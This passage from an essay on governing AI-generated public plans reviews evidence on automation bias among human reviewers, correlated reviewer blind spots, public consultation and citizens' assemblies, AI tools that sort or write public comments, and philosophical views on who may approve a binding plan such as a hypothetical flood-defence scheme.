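They did better when a score was too low. Among calls with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. The visits supported their judgement, since more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

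De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this result to several conditions. Staff knew what the caller had reported and had time to look up the family's records, which were correct even when the program misread them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed. The study couldn't separate these causes and didn't establish whether people hired later would do as well. Green treated the result as an exception to a larger body of evidence.

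*When Combinations of Humans and AI are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a later review that pooled 106 experiments, gives Green some support. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite it for the finding that people and AI together do worse on average than the better of the two alone. A person with AI help may still do better than the same person without it. The finding undercuts the idea that adding a human always improves a good system. It is less useful for public plans, because an agency rarely knows in advance whether its staff or its software would draw up the better plan.

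All of this work predates the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, but newer experiments also find that people both follow wrong advice and reject correct advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples with AI advice. They switched to the AI's side of a diagnostic threshold 67 times, which introduced 38 errors (in about 7% of all assessments) and corrected 29. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a sample from the US Military Academy and a sample of the public both rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

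In both experiments, people made their own judgement before they saw the machine's. Reviewers of a plan can rarely do this, because they are unlikely to have worked out their own timetable for a hundred schools before the program produces one. Bad plans may therefore be harder for them to resist than bad advice was for the medical experts.

The evidence so far supports Green's view that having a human reviewer guarantees very little. But his claim that people cannot provide reliable oversight is too broad, because the Allegheny staff corrected many errors when they had good information from outside the program.

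### Why more reviewers may not help much

If one reviewer misses too many errors, an agency can appoint several. Suppose each reviewer finds any given flaw with probability 0.4, which is close to the lowest detection rate in the agent studies. If three reviewers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216

Together they would find almost four flaws out of five. But reviewers with the same training who read the same documents also tend to miss the same things. Suppose that 30% of flaws are invisible to all of them and that the 0.4 applies only to the rest. The chance that all three miss a flaw is then

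0.3 + 0.7 × 0.216 ≈ 0.45

| Similar reviewers | Flaws missed if all are visible | Flaws missed if 30% are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 72% |
| 3 | 22% | 45% |
| 5 | 8% | 35% |
| 10 | 1% | 30% |

If 0.4 is each reviewer's success rate across all flaws, including the invisible ones, three reviewers together miss about 36% of the flaws. In either case, adding more similar reviewers cannot bring the share missed below 30%.

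A different kind of reviewer can find flaws that the others cannot see. Adding a fourth reviewer like the first three reduces the share of missed flaws from 45% to 39%. If the fourth reviewer instead finds none of the ordinary flaws but 40% of those the others cannot see, the share falls to 33%, twice the improvement. That reviewer could have been a parent in Boston, a hospital resident at Stanford or a bus driver in Louisville. An AI critic would also need different blind spots from the other reviewers.

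The 30% figure is invented, but reviewers do tend to miss the same errors. At the detection rates Beck and colleagues measured, three independent reviewers would all miss a swapped digit less than 1% of the time, but an error about the rules 33% of the time. Beck and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who corrected a machine's suggestions left more systematic errors than people who worked without suggestions. If three officials have all read the same AI-written summary of a plan, their agreement is much weaker evidence than three separate opinions.

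### From office tasks to public plans

Motivated experts can probably find more errors than the detection rates in these experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Most of the studies that found it used people paid to do small online jobs, who had no stake in the task. A transport official who will be held responsible for late buses has more reason to check a plan carefully.

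Other differences make public plans harder to review. The plans that Ghosh and colleagues used had at most six steps and one planted error, so one person could keep the whole plan in mind, which nobody can do with a national electoral map. About half of the items in the experiments were wrong, which gave participants a reason to stay alert. An official who has approved ten sound plans in a row probably looks less carefully at the eleventh.

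The researchers also had an answer key, which doesn't exist for a public plan. Even the aquarium question was ambiguous, because ticket prices changed from day to day. Of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. In a dispute over school hours, much of the disagreement is about what would count as a good answer. None of these experiments tested whether reviewers can tell when a plan has the wrong goal.

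The exact percentages should therefore not be applied to government reviewers. It is more likely that these reviewers, too, would spot wrong figures more easily than broken rules and be less suspicious of a result when the method looks sensible. As AI systems improve, the remaining errors may also become harder to see. Ghosh and colleagues generated their plans with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and expect the results to change with better models.

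### What helps reviewers

Among the ways to help reviewers find errors, access to independent evidence has the best support from real workplaces. The Allegheny staff could look at records that had not passed through the faulty calculation. For a timetable, the equivalent would be the enrolment files, survey replies and full list of changes, in a form that reviewers can sort themselves.

Expertise helps people use that evidence. The hotline staff knew how to read a family's records because they had once worked without a score. A district that stops employing people who can plan bus routes by hand may save money for some years and then find that nobody on its staff can judge the program's routes.

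The evidence on whether more time helps reviewers is mixed. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between time spent and accuracy, although slower participants did better after controlling for other differences. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure made medical experts' errors larger when they followed wrong advice, but it did not make them follow it more often. Extra days probably help reviewers most when they have data to examine or tests to run.

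There is less evidence on whether seeing alternative plans helps reviewers find errors. Participants in the agent studies asked to see other options, and one complained that people could check only the path the agent had taken. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not test whether seeing other options helped. Mexico's electoral board compares rival maps, but nobody has measured how many flaws it would have missed without them.

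Reviewers also need the power to refuse. The Allegheny staff could, with a supervisor's approval, and turned down about a third of the calls that the program flagged. The judges in Green's examples often used this power badly, so it works only if reviewers also have good evidence and the skill to read it. Refusing should also be easy. In the emissions experiment, people reported fewer errors when they had to supply the correct figure. Requiring reviewers to offer a better timetable before they can reject one would probably discourage them far more, because drawing up a timetable for a hundred schools takes software and staff. It is safer to let reviewers describe the fault and send the plan back for the planners to fix.

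## What does consulting affected people add, and when does it change the plan?

A reviewer who can send a plan back still needs to know what is wrong with it, and the people it affects often know. They can supply missing facts, for example that a family at Boston's Henderson School needs almost two hours to get out of the house. They can also supply missing values, meaning how much one aim should count against another. Finally, they can give or withhold consent, meaning their willingness to live with the plan once it is in force.

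Establishing facts, learning how people weigh trade-offs, and getting consent each require different people. One parent is enough to establish a fact. An agency has to hear from something like a cross-section of the city to find out how residents weigh later starts for teenagers against early finishes for small children. Consent depends on everyone the plan binds, and most of them never come to a meeting. A consultation can therefore succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others.

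### Evidence from environmental decisions

Much of the research concerns American environmental agencies. The US Environmental Protection Agency, the Department of Energy and the Food and Drug Administration asked the National Research Council whether public participation achieves what its supporters want. The council's 2008 report, *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making*, concluded in its chapter "The Effects of Public Participation" that participation is associated, on average, with better decisions, more legitimacy and a greater capacity to handle later problems. The report also said that participation can make matters worse, and that researchers who study it may be biased in its favour.

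The panel relied heavily on one large study, described in Beierle and Cayford's *Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation* (2001) and published in full as a book in 2002. Their team screened more than 1,800 written accounts of public involvement in US environmental decisions and kept 239. They scored each case on more than 100 attributes, usually as low, medium or high. Two people separately scored about a tenth of the cases and had to agree at least two-thirds of the time.

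| Goal | Cases scored | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educating participants | 117 | 9% | 15% | 77% |
| Improving the decision | 172 | 18% | 14% | 68% |
| Resolving conflict | 165 | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| Bringing in public values | 195 | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Building trust in the agency | 86 | 41% | 14% | 45% |

The scores for improving the decision are the most relevant to whether consultation supplies missing facts. *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (Beierle 2000) found that in most of the same cases, either the decision was better than the alternatives or participants had added information, ideas or analysis. More than 80% of the cases concerned a single place, such as a polluted site or a park, where neighbours are likely to know things that officials don't. But Beierle had no comparable set of decisions made without the public, and one of his tests was whether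 participants or the people who wrote up the cases thought the decision had improved. His study is good evidence that participants contribute facts, but weaker evidence of how much those facts improved the decisions.

The scores for public values look less impressive because the participants often didn't resemble the wider public. Beierle and Cayford found that they were socially and economically similar to it in only about a quarter of the cases with data, and that anyone tried to consult people outside the group in fewer than half.

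Agreement among participants doesn't always mean that everyone affected consents. The National Academies panel reports that over 90% of negotiations and mediations were highly successful overall, compared with less than a quarter of public meetings and hearings. Yet Beierle and Cayford found that in 36% of the 73 consensus-seeking cases that resolved a conflict, groups reached consensus by leaving out awkward people or subjects.

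People left out of an agreement can still fight it. Near Rochester, New York, a state agency chose 11 people to recommend how to control the local deer, and they agreed on a plan. Protesters came to the press conference, opponents obtained a court order that delayed the plan, and someone left fake pipe bombs at two households that supported it. When the EPA negotiated rules for cleaner petrol with industry and environmental groups, the motorists who would pay for it had no part in the talks, and many were furious when they found out.

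An experiment by Arvai, which the National Academies panel describes, shows that the appearance of consultation can raise support. He gave 378 people the same information about the risks and benefits of a nuclear generator for a NASA space mission. Some read that experts had planned the mission, and others that the public had shaped it as much as experts had. Those who believed the public had taken part were more supportive, even though they had not taken part themselves and both groups ranked the risks similarly. An agency could therefore win support with a consultation that had no effect on the plan, at least until people found out.

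Satisfied participants don't always behave differently afterwards. Langbein compared eight rules that the EPA had negotiated with interested parties to six it had made in the usual way. The 152 participants she surveyed and interviewed rated the negotiated rules better on 13 of 15 measures, but lawsuits were just as frequent. In another study, people involved in managing 20 estuaries under a participatory federal programme reported more trust and fairness than people at 10 other estuaries, yet they cooperated less in practice. The panel suggests that the programme may have attracted estuaries with harder problems.

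### Do written comments change rules?

US federal agencies usually publish a draft rule and invite written comments before finalizing it. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction others wanted. Comments can evidently change a rule, although this kind of study can't rule out that private lobbying caused some of the changes.

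*A People-centered, Power-conscious Regulatory Democracy Balancing Distributive Justice and Delivery Efficacy* (Goodwin, 2026) puts much of the blame on timing. By the time a draft appears, the agency has defined the problem and narrowed the range of solutions. The questions still open are mostly technical. Few members of the public can judge them, but companies can, and some submit hundreds of pages, partly to prepare for a lawsuit.

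Goodwin would instead consult people with direct experience of a problem while the agency is still deciding what to do, and bring in technical experts later. He borrows the philosopher John Dewey's point that the wearer of a shoe knows where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows how to fix it. But Goodwin is arguing for a reform, and a simpler explanation for the success of business comments is that companies can put a figure on what a rule will cost them. Both explanations suggest that a comment is most likely to succeed when it contains something the agency can use at that stage.

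### How people built their own allocation formula

When people comment on a draft, the agency still controls the formula. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let the people involved build the formula themselves. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. On a busy day, each dispatcher had to find recipients for more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose what was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations.

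The researchers recruited 23 participants: three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. They used earlier interviews to identify eight factors that people thought should matter, including travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since an organisation had last received food.

Each participant then answered 40 to 50 questions that described two imaginary recipients and asked which should get a donation. From the answers, a program estimated how much weight that person gave to each factor:

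score = (weight 1 × travel time) + (weight 2 × poverty rate) + …

If someone kept choosing the nearer organisation, the program's model of their choices would give travel time a large negative weight. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, such as points for each level of poverty. Fifteen people completed both exercises, looked at graphs of their two models and saw the cases where the models disagreed. Ten chose the model the program had learned, and five chose the rules they had written. Lee and colleagues trained models for the other eight participants from their answers alone.

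When a donation came in, each person's model ranked the eligible organisations, and a voting method called the Borda count combined the rankings. With three options, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. Suppose Ann ranks three food pantries A, B, C and Ben ranks them B, C, A. Pantry A gets 2 points, B gets 3 and C gets 1, so B wins. If Ann has three votes and Ben has one, A gets 6 points and B gets 5, so A wins.

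The number of votes each person has can thus decide the outcome, and the participants set those numbers too. Nearly all thought influence should depend on a person's role. Their average proposal gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Since each group divided its votes equally, a staff member had about 15 votes out of 100 and a recipient organisation's representative had three.

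The program showed a dispatcher the top twelve organisations, with each one's points and how each group of participants had ranked it. The dispatcher then made the final decision. Participants liked having a person in charge because a dispatcher might know, for example, that the staff at one place loved peaches and made peach pies.

Lee and colleagues tested the program on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, on which 0 means every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 means one receives them all. The index was 68 under the dispatchers and 42 under the program. The half of the organisations that received least got about 20% of the donations under the program, compared with about 5% under the dispatchers. Donations also went to poorer areas, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

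These gains don't show that participation produced a better formula, because the researchers compared the program with busy dispatchers who tended to remember the places they had used recently. Any program that considers every organisation would probably spread donations more widely, and one that chose at random scored 32 on the same index. A fairer comparison would have been a formula that the charity's staff wrote on their own. The test also used old records, so it couldn't show whether volunteers would have accepted the new trips.

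The interviews are more informative about what participation added. Staff learned about volunteers' priorities and their own without needing new facts about food or roads. They had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. When the volunteers' models varied widely, one employee began to doubt the weight she had given travel time and said that the charity mostly heard from people who complained. Staff also found that they disagreed about whether to favour large or medium-sized organisations.

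Everyone interviewed said the process increased their trust in the program and the charity. But one volunteer lost some trust in the charity after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. Showing people one another's priorities can reveal a conflict that an agency might have preferred to leave vague.

A participant's stated values also depended on how they were elicited. When one of the charity's staff wrote rules, she gave more weight to poverty and income. When she chose between two recipients, she gave more weight to travel time, because the choices reminded her of her daily work. She kept the model based on her choices. A public agency that used only one method would not have noticed the difference.

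The people who ate the food had no vote. The charity had no contact details for them, and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how deliveries worked, so employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them. All but one of the participants were white. The researchers planned to recruit more widely in their next step.

Newer systems can replace the fifty questions with a conversation. The agents that Drossman and colleagues built for school start times do this, but they have been tried only on simulated parents and principals. Interviews with real people have been done on a much larger scale. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that in 2025 the AI company Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users of its chatbot Claude in a single week. The users spoke 70 languages and lived in 159 countries, and the interviews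 covered how they used AI and what they hoped to do with it. Landemore, a political theorist who promotes citizens' assemblies, complains that a small internal team still wrote the company's next set of principles for Claude, with advice from a few outside experts. The 23 people in Pittsburgh had much more influence over a formula than the 81,000 users had over those principles.

### Who turns up

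Open meetings attract people with the time and a reason to come. The political scientists Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer took the names of people who had spoken about proposed housing at planning and zoning meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns and matched them to voter records. Speakers were older than other voters and more likely to be men and homeowners. About 63% opposed the housing and about 15% supported it, although Massachusetts voters had chosen in a 2010 referendum to keep the state's affordable-housing law.

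Such meetings can stop plans that would help people who do not attend. A neighbour knows that a new block of flats will bring two years of noise, but its future tenants may not yet know they will live there. Ito suspected a similar imbalance in the protests against Boston's timetable.

This is a serious objection to using a meeting to measure what a population values or will accept, but a weaker one to using it to collect facts. If a homeowner says that a sewer floods whenever it rains, an engineer can check the claim, whatever the homeowner's motives. An agency can therefore keep its meetings open and investigate the claims people make there, but it would be a mistake to count the speakers as a measure of public opinion.

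### Choosing participants by lot

An agency can use a mini-public to learn about people's values. Organisers invite people at random, choose among the volunteers so that the group resembles the population, and give its members time to hear evidence and question experts. Many of those invited decline, so the group never matches the population perfectly, but people cannot gain a seat by being angry or well organised.

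The National Academies panel reviewed research on deliberative polls, in which a random sample answers questions before and after discussing an issue. Participants learned about the subject, and those who learned most changed their opinions most, regardless of social status. Their opinions were as likely to move apart as together, but their rankings of the options became more consistent with one another, which helps an agency that has to choose the weights in a formula.

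Cost limits how often governments can hold citizens' assemblies. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, which brought together 150 people over several months in 2019 and 2020, cost more than €5 million. Convening a few dozen residents for several weekends to discuss a school timetable would cost far less, but the district would still have to pay for recruitment, facilitators, experts and childcare.

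Governments appear to follow the advice fairly often. *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports what happened to the recommendations in 55 cases. Authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in about three-quarters of those cases, and none in about one in ten. The true rate may be lower, since organisers have more reason to keep records when a government acts on the advice. The French convention made 149 proposals, which President Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". He immediately rejected three, and the law that followed weakened or dropped many others.

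A mini-public is also a poor way to find rare facts. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random panel of 100 people has about a 63% chance of including at least one of its members:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

For a group that makes up one in 500 people, such as the families at a single small school, the chance falls to about 18%, so an agency has to seek these people out. It can choose a panel that reflects the city to get a fair judgement about values, and separately invite the families with most at stake to give evidence about facts the panel would lack.

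A panel also cannot consent on behalf of everyone else. Its members change their minds because they spend days on the subject, and the rest of the population has not. Beierle and Cayford found the same problem in environmental decisions. Their cases scored highest on educating participants, but only about a quarter of those with data had successfully informed the wider public.

### When AI reads the responses

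A large consultation can produce more text than officials have time to read. To help, the UK government built Consult, a tool that uses a language model to identify the themes in written answers and assigns each answer to one or more of them. In May 2025 the government reported on the first live trial, which covered more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. According to the government, the tool found nearly the same themes as officials did, and experts checked its work.

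Agreement on themes is a reasonable test when the aim is to learn what most people said, but a weak one for finding missing facts, because a decisive fact may appear in only one answer. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines a transit plan that attracts 10,000 comments, 200 of which describe its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might group those under "community impact" or omit them. A tool that misclassified all 200 and sorted the rest correctly would still be 98% accurate.

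Weinberg adds that current tools tend to make people sound more united than they were. When comments are in several languages, the tools often adopt the framing of the majority language. Officials who read by hand under a deadline also lose minority views, so he proposes independent tests comparing how well the tools and human readers preserve them. Tools that do worse than the human readers would be ineligible for public use. He would also show participants how the system had classified their comments and let them report mistakes, since each participant knows their own comment thoroughly.

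Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. Weinberg thinks a city government could not have done this by older means. Without an AI summary, most responses to a consultation of that size might go unread. It seems sensible to have the tool sort the responses by theme, and to have officials read a random sample from each theme and every response the tool could not assign to one.

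### When AI helps to write them

AI can also increase the number of comments. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in and around Los Angeles, voted on rules that would have set fees on new gas appliances, starting at $100 for furnaces and $50 for water heaters. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. Items on the board's agenda usually attract only a handful of comments, but more than 20,000 opposing the rules arrived through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for campaigns. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

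Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that the district's cybersecurity team contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it. The sample is far too small to estimate how many of the 20,000 messages were false, and the district drew no firm conclusion from it. CiviClick's chief executive has said the campaign contacted more than half a million people, so many of the messages may have come from real opponents. It is unclear what the AI did.

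The effect on the vote is also uncertain, despite the headline. People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. But almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, according to the consultant who ran the campaign, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. Many of the opponents among the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting were worried about cost. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026) reports similar allegations against CiviClick over gas infrastructure in North Carolina.

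A person who asks a chatbot to help express a real objection has done nothing wrong, and this may help people who find official language difficult. Sending a comment in someone's name without their knowledge is fraud, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Agencies can check for this before the vote by asking a random sample of the named senders whether they sent their comments, and getting enough replies to estimate how many are fraudulent.

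They can also give less weight to volume. Twenty thousand versions of the same complaint contain about as many facts as one, so an agency that reads for facts loses little besides time. A board that treats the number of emails as a measure of public consent is much easier to mislead. That was already a mistake when campaigns used form letters, but identical wording was one of the few warning signs, and AI can now word each message differently.

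### AI as a mediator

A more hopeful use of AI is to help people find a position they can share. Tessler and colleagues tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), using a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several possible group statements. Another model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting procedure used those predictions to pick a winner. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

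The experiments involved more than 5,700 people in Britain. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and found them clearer and less biased. Groups were also less divided after the process. When the researchers repeated the exercise with about 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population, opinions again moved closer together.

A margin of 56 to 44 is modest, but the system could serve many groups at once, which human mediators can't. Its method resembles that of *WeBuildAI*, since both model each person's preferences and count the model's predictions as that person's vote. The important difference is that the participants in Pittsburgh could inspect their models and choose between two versions, whereas people can't see the rankings this system predicts for them unless someone shows them.

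A statement that a group endorses is not yet a plan. Members of these groups did not have to divide a fixed number of buses or accept an early start for their own children, and agreement is easier when nobody has to give anything up. The system also had only the facts that participants gave it. It would suit an early discussion of a plan's aims better than a dispute over a finished timetable.

Models may also push a shared text towards their own views. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent's. She proposes starting with a fast AI-run consultation and then having citizens' assemblies revise or replace its results. Her proposal concerns global rules for AI, but the order also makes sense for a city, because the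 AI consultation can gather many opinions quickly and a representative group of people can then decide which should shape the plan.

### What lets a comment change a plan

Timing probably matters most, because an agency can easily change its aims before it has built a plan around them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking* quotes the National Research Council's view that the "power to define the questions" is critical. But people who comment early can't yet see how the plan will affect them, as Boston's families found. An agency therefore needs at least two rounds of consultation, one on the aims and another on a draft that it is still willing to change.

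In that second round, people need to see alternatives. If a district publishes three timetables instead of one, with the cost of each and the number of families whose day would shift by more than an hour, a parent can say which sacrifice seems reasonable rather than only support or oppose a single plan. After seeing the program's recommendations, seven participants in *WeBuildAI* similarly asked for each group's first choice, which the combined ranking often left out of the top twelve.

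People also need to see their own outcome. Few parents would learn much from hearing that the median start time moves by an hour, but a parent who looks up a child's school and sees "ends at 1:55" knows whether the family can manage. The program has already calculated these results, so a simple search page would be easy to build. The page should ask parents what problems the new time would cause as well as whether they like it, because the district can check a conflict with a nurse's shift or a clinic and turn it into a constraint. None of the studies described here measured how many more faults such a page would uncover. A district could find out by first giving it to families at half of its schools.

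Finally, the agency should publish an answer to each substantial objection before it decides. US law already requires something like this for many federal rules. Goodwin proposes that agencies also record, with both the draft and the final rule, whom they consulted and what changed as a result. For an AI-generated plan, the agency can also test the change that objectors want and include the results in its answer. If parents ask the district not to open a school for medically fragile children before 8:00, staff can add that constraint, run the program again and publish how many extra buses it would require and which other schools would have to move. Parents can then dispute the figure, and the school board can decide whether the protection justifies the extra buses and the changes at other schools.

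## Who has the right to approve a plan that binds everyone?

When parents and a school district disagree about whether a protection is worth its cost, somebody has to decide for both. The right to decide is called authority, and having a good plan does not by itself give anyone that right. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, separates three questions about any use of power: whether it serves a justified end, whether the people who hold it follow proper rules, and whether they have the right to hold it.

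People usually defend one of four views about who has the right to approve a plan that binds everyone. Some think good results justify a plan, no matter who made it. Others would give the right to qualified experts, an elected body, or the people the plan affects.

### A plan that gives up a village

A hypothetical estuary has a city of 200,000 people and a village of 600. A planning program has a fixed budget for flood defences and an instruction to minimise expected deaths over the next 50 years. Its best plan spends the whole budget on the city's walls and lets storm water flood the village. The villagers would get compensation and new homes elsewhere, but the village would be permanently lost.

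| | High walls for the city only | Lower walls for both places |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths over 50 years | 20 | 50 |
| People who lose their homes | 600 | 0 |

The program's plan saves 30 lives. If all 30 people live in the city, each resident's risk of drowning over the 50 years falls by about 1 in 6,700, while each villager is certain to lose a home.

### If good results are enough

*The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) describes "pure instrumentalists", who judge a way of making decisions solely by its consequences. Danaher doubts that anyone holds the pure view, although Lazar cites the philosopher Richard Arneson as defending something close to it.

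The flood case shows why the view is attractive. The 30 people who would drown over 50 years have a claim too. That is 0.6 deaths a year, so two years of hearings would lead to 1.2 more deaths on average. Anyone who insists on the hearings is asking people in the city to bear that risk. Cohen and colleagues say that agencies also lose legitimacy when they spend years on procedure and never fix the harm they set out to address.

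Danaher objects that someone who cared only about outcomes could justify cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate. An instrumentalist can answer that the cruelty is itself a bad outcome, and Danaher accepts that the line between outcome and procedure is blurred. An instrumentalist could likewise count the villagers' humiliation at being moved without a hearing as a bad outcome.

A more practical difficulty is that people must approve a plan when they have only a forecast of its results. Lazar discusses a similar problem in medicine, where most patients would choose a drug that works for unknown reasons over a less effective one that doctors understand. He thinks this is reasonable because trials have measured the drug's effects, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. The flood plan lacks most of this. Nobody can run a trial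 of the walls across a hundred identical estuaries, and the villagers' interests conflict with the city's.

Before work begins, someone who cares only about results should therefore want independent forecasts, tests of the model against past floods, and an estimate of the harms the formula leaves out. Someone would then have to judge whether the forecasts are good enough, so in practice the decision goes to whoever can judge forecasts.

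### If experts should approve it

It is hard to deny that some public decisions are better than others, and that some people are better at telling which. The case for expert approval is that these people should have the authority to decide because the results would probably be better. Philosophers call such a system epistocracy, or rule by those who know. Jason Brennan gives it a moral basis in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, arguing that citizens have a right to competent treatment by anyone who holds power over them. He was writing about voters, but the same right would entitle a city's residents to flood walls designed by competent people. A more modest version gives experts authority only within a narrow technical field, much as many countries let a central bank set interest rates.

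Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, accepts both claims but rejects the conclusion. He calls the step from knowledge to authority the "expert/boss fallacy", because someone may be correct about what to do and still have no right to give orders. A doctor knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

Since most people never consented to their government, Estlund proposes instead that a justification for political power must be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. This test excludes some views, such as the belief that one race may rule another, but it counts some mistaken views as qualified. Estlund argues that even if the pope did have special knowledge of God's will, governments could not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists. By the same reasoning, a villager's objection that the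 engineers are not the right judges may count even if it is mistaken.

*Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that this test does not block every form of expert rule. Other critics think the test would also rule out majority rule, because some reasonable people object to that too. Brennan concedes that epistocracy seems to fail the test but thinks universal suffrage is more unjust.

Two other objections to expert rule do not depend on Estlund's test. Daniel Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that an expert's authority makes up for other people's poor judgement, so it is justified only if obeying the expert does not expose them to much the same problem again. Councillors who can't judge a flood model may be just as unable to tell which of two rival modellers to trust. *Estlund on Epistocracy* points out that the available options can depend on who decides, so ordinary people might get a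 better result than experts even if they choose less well. In the estuary, farmers might offer fields for a flood basin to a council they helped elect, but refuse them to a board of engineers.

I think a simpler objection is decisive against expert approval of this plan. Flood engineers know how high the water is likely to rise, but they are not trained to judge how many lives justify destroying a village. Before work began, engineers with no stake in the project should certify the water levels, the strength of the walls and the estimates of deaths. Their certificate would be good evidence for whoever decides, but it would not settle whether to give up the village.

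### If an elected body must decide

An elected body can make that judgement on behalf of both the city and the village. Lazar argues that power over other people threatens their equality and their control over their common life, unless they have granted the power and can take it back. In his later *Lecture I* (2024), he holds that cost-benefit analysis alone cannot justify governing power. His example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. In his view, the board has no authority to govern because Facebook created it by its own decision. A flood agency that appointed its own ethics panel would have the same problem, however careful the panel was.

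Estlund argues that a vote can bind people who think it went the wrong way, within limits, when the process is better than chance at reaching the right decision and is acceptable to every qualified point of view. Fairness alone is not enough, because a coin toss is also fair and costs much less than an election. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer must not free a convicted prisoner just because he privately thinks the jury made a mistake. The verdict binds him because evidence, cross-examination and discussion make trials tend to reach the right answer.

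So a parliament could bind the villagers even if it chose the wrong plan. But Estlund also says juries would lose their authority if jurors made little effort to reach good verdicts. A parliament that passed the flood plan without reading it would give the villagers much less reason to comply.

The villagers' main worry is that they could lose every vote, because they make up only 0.3% of the estuary's population. If the village lay across a national border, its people would have had no part in electing the city's parliament.

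Before work began, the elected body would need legal power over the land, the finished plan with its alternatives, and a real chance to refuse. Lazar compares authorising power without knowing how it will be used to giving consent without knowing what one is consenting to. Boston's School Committee voted for a set of aims before a final timetable existed, so on his account its vote gave only weak authority for any particular school's hours. He also wants a record that traces each decision back to someone the public authorised, because contractors often change a law when they turn it into software.

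### If affected people must share in the decision

The political scientist Robert Dahl stated in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in that government, an idea now called the all-affected principle. Danaher links the philosopher Jürgen Habermas to a related idea, that people affected by a decision should be able to understand what is happening and contribute to it. Under the all-affected principle, consultation is not enough, because the villagers have a claim to a share in the decision even if they have no new facts to offer.

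It is hard to say who belongs in the group, because nobody knows which village the program will give up until it has run. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that a consistent version of the principle would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything, since almost anyone might be affected by some possible decision.

It is also hard to say how large each person's share of the decision should be. The city would outvote the village if everyone had an equal vote, but a veto would let 600 people expose the city to 30 more deaths, even though its residents are affected too. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey have proposed giving people power in proportion to their stakes. In the estuary, 600 lost homes would carry the same total weight as 30 lives if losing a home counted one-twentieth as much as dying. A higher or lower figure would tip the vote, so people who disagreed about values would also disagree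 about how to set the voting weights.

The principle works better if people use it before the program runs. All the villages on the estuary could help decide when the region may give up a village, what compensation its people would get and who must hear their objections. None of them would know which village the program will choose, so each would have a reason to want fair terms. This takes time, and Cohen and colleagues warn that extra procedural stages can favour people who have money and lawyers. For example, a rich village might use those stages to get the water directed towards a poor one.

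### Where the answers part

The four answers lead to the same conclusion about a plan if experts have checked it, parliament has approved it, the villagers have helped shape it, and it turns out to be right. They differ when one of these conditions is missing.

| What happens in the estuary | Good results | Expert approval | Elected approval | Share for affected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor builds the walls without permission, and the forecast proves right | Justified | Not justified | Not justified | Not justified |
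| Engineers approve the plan, but parliament and the villagers have no say | Depends on the results | Justified | Not justified | Not justified |
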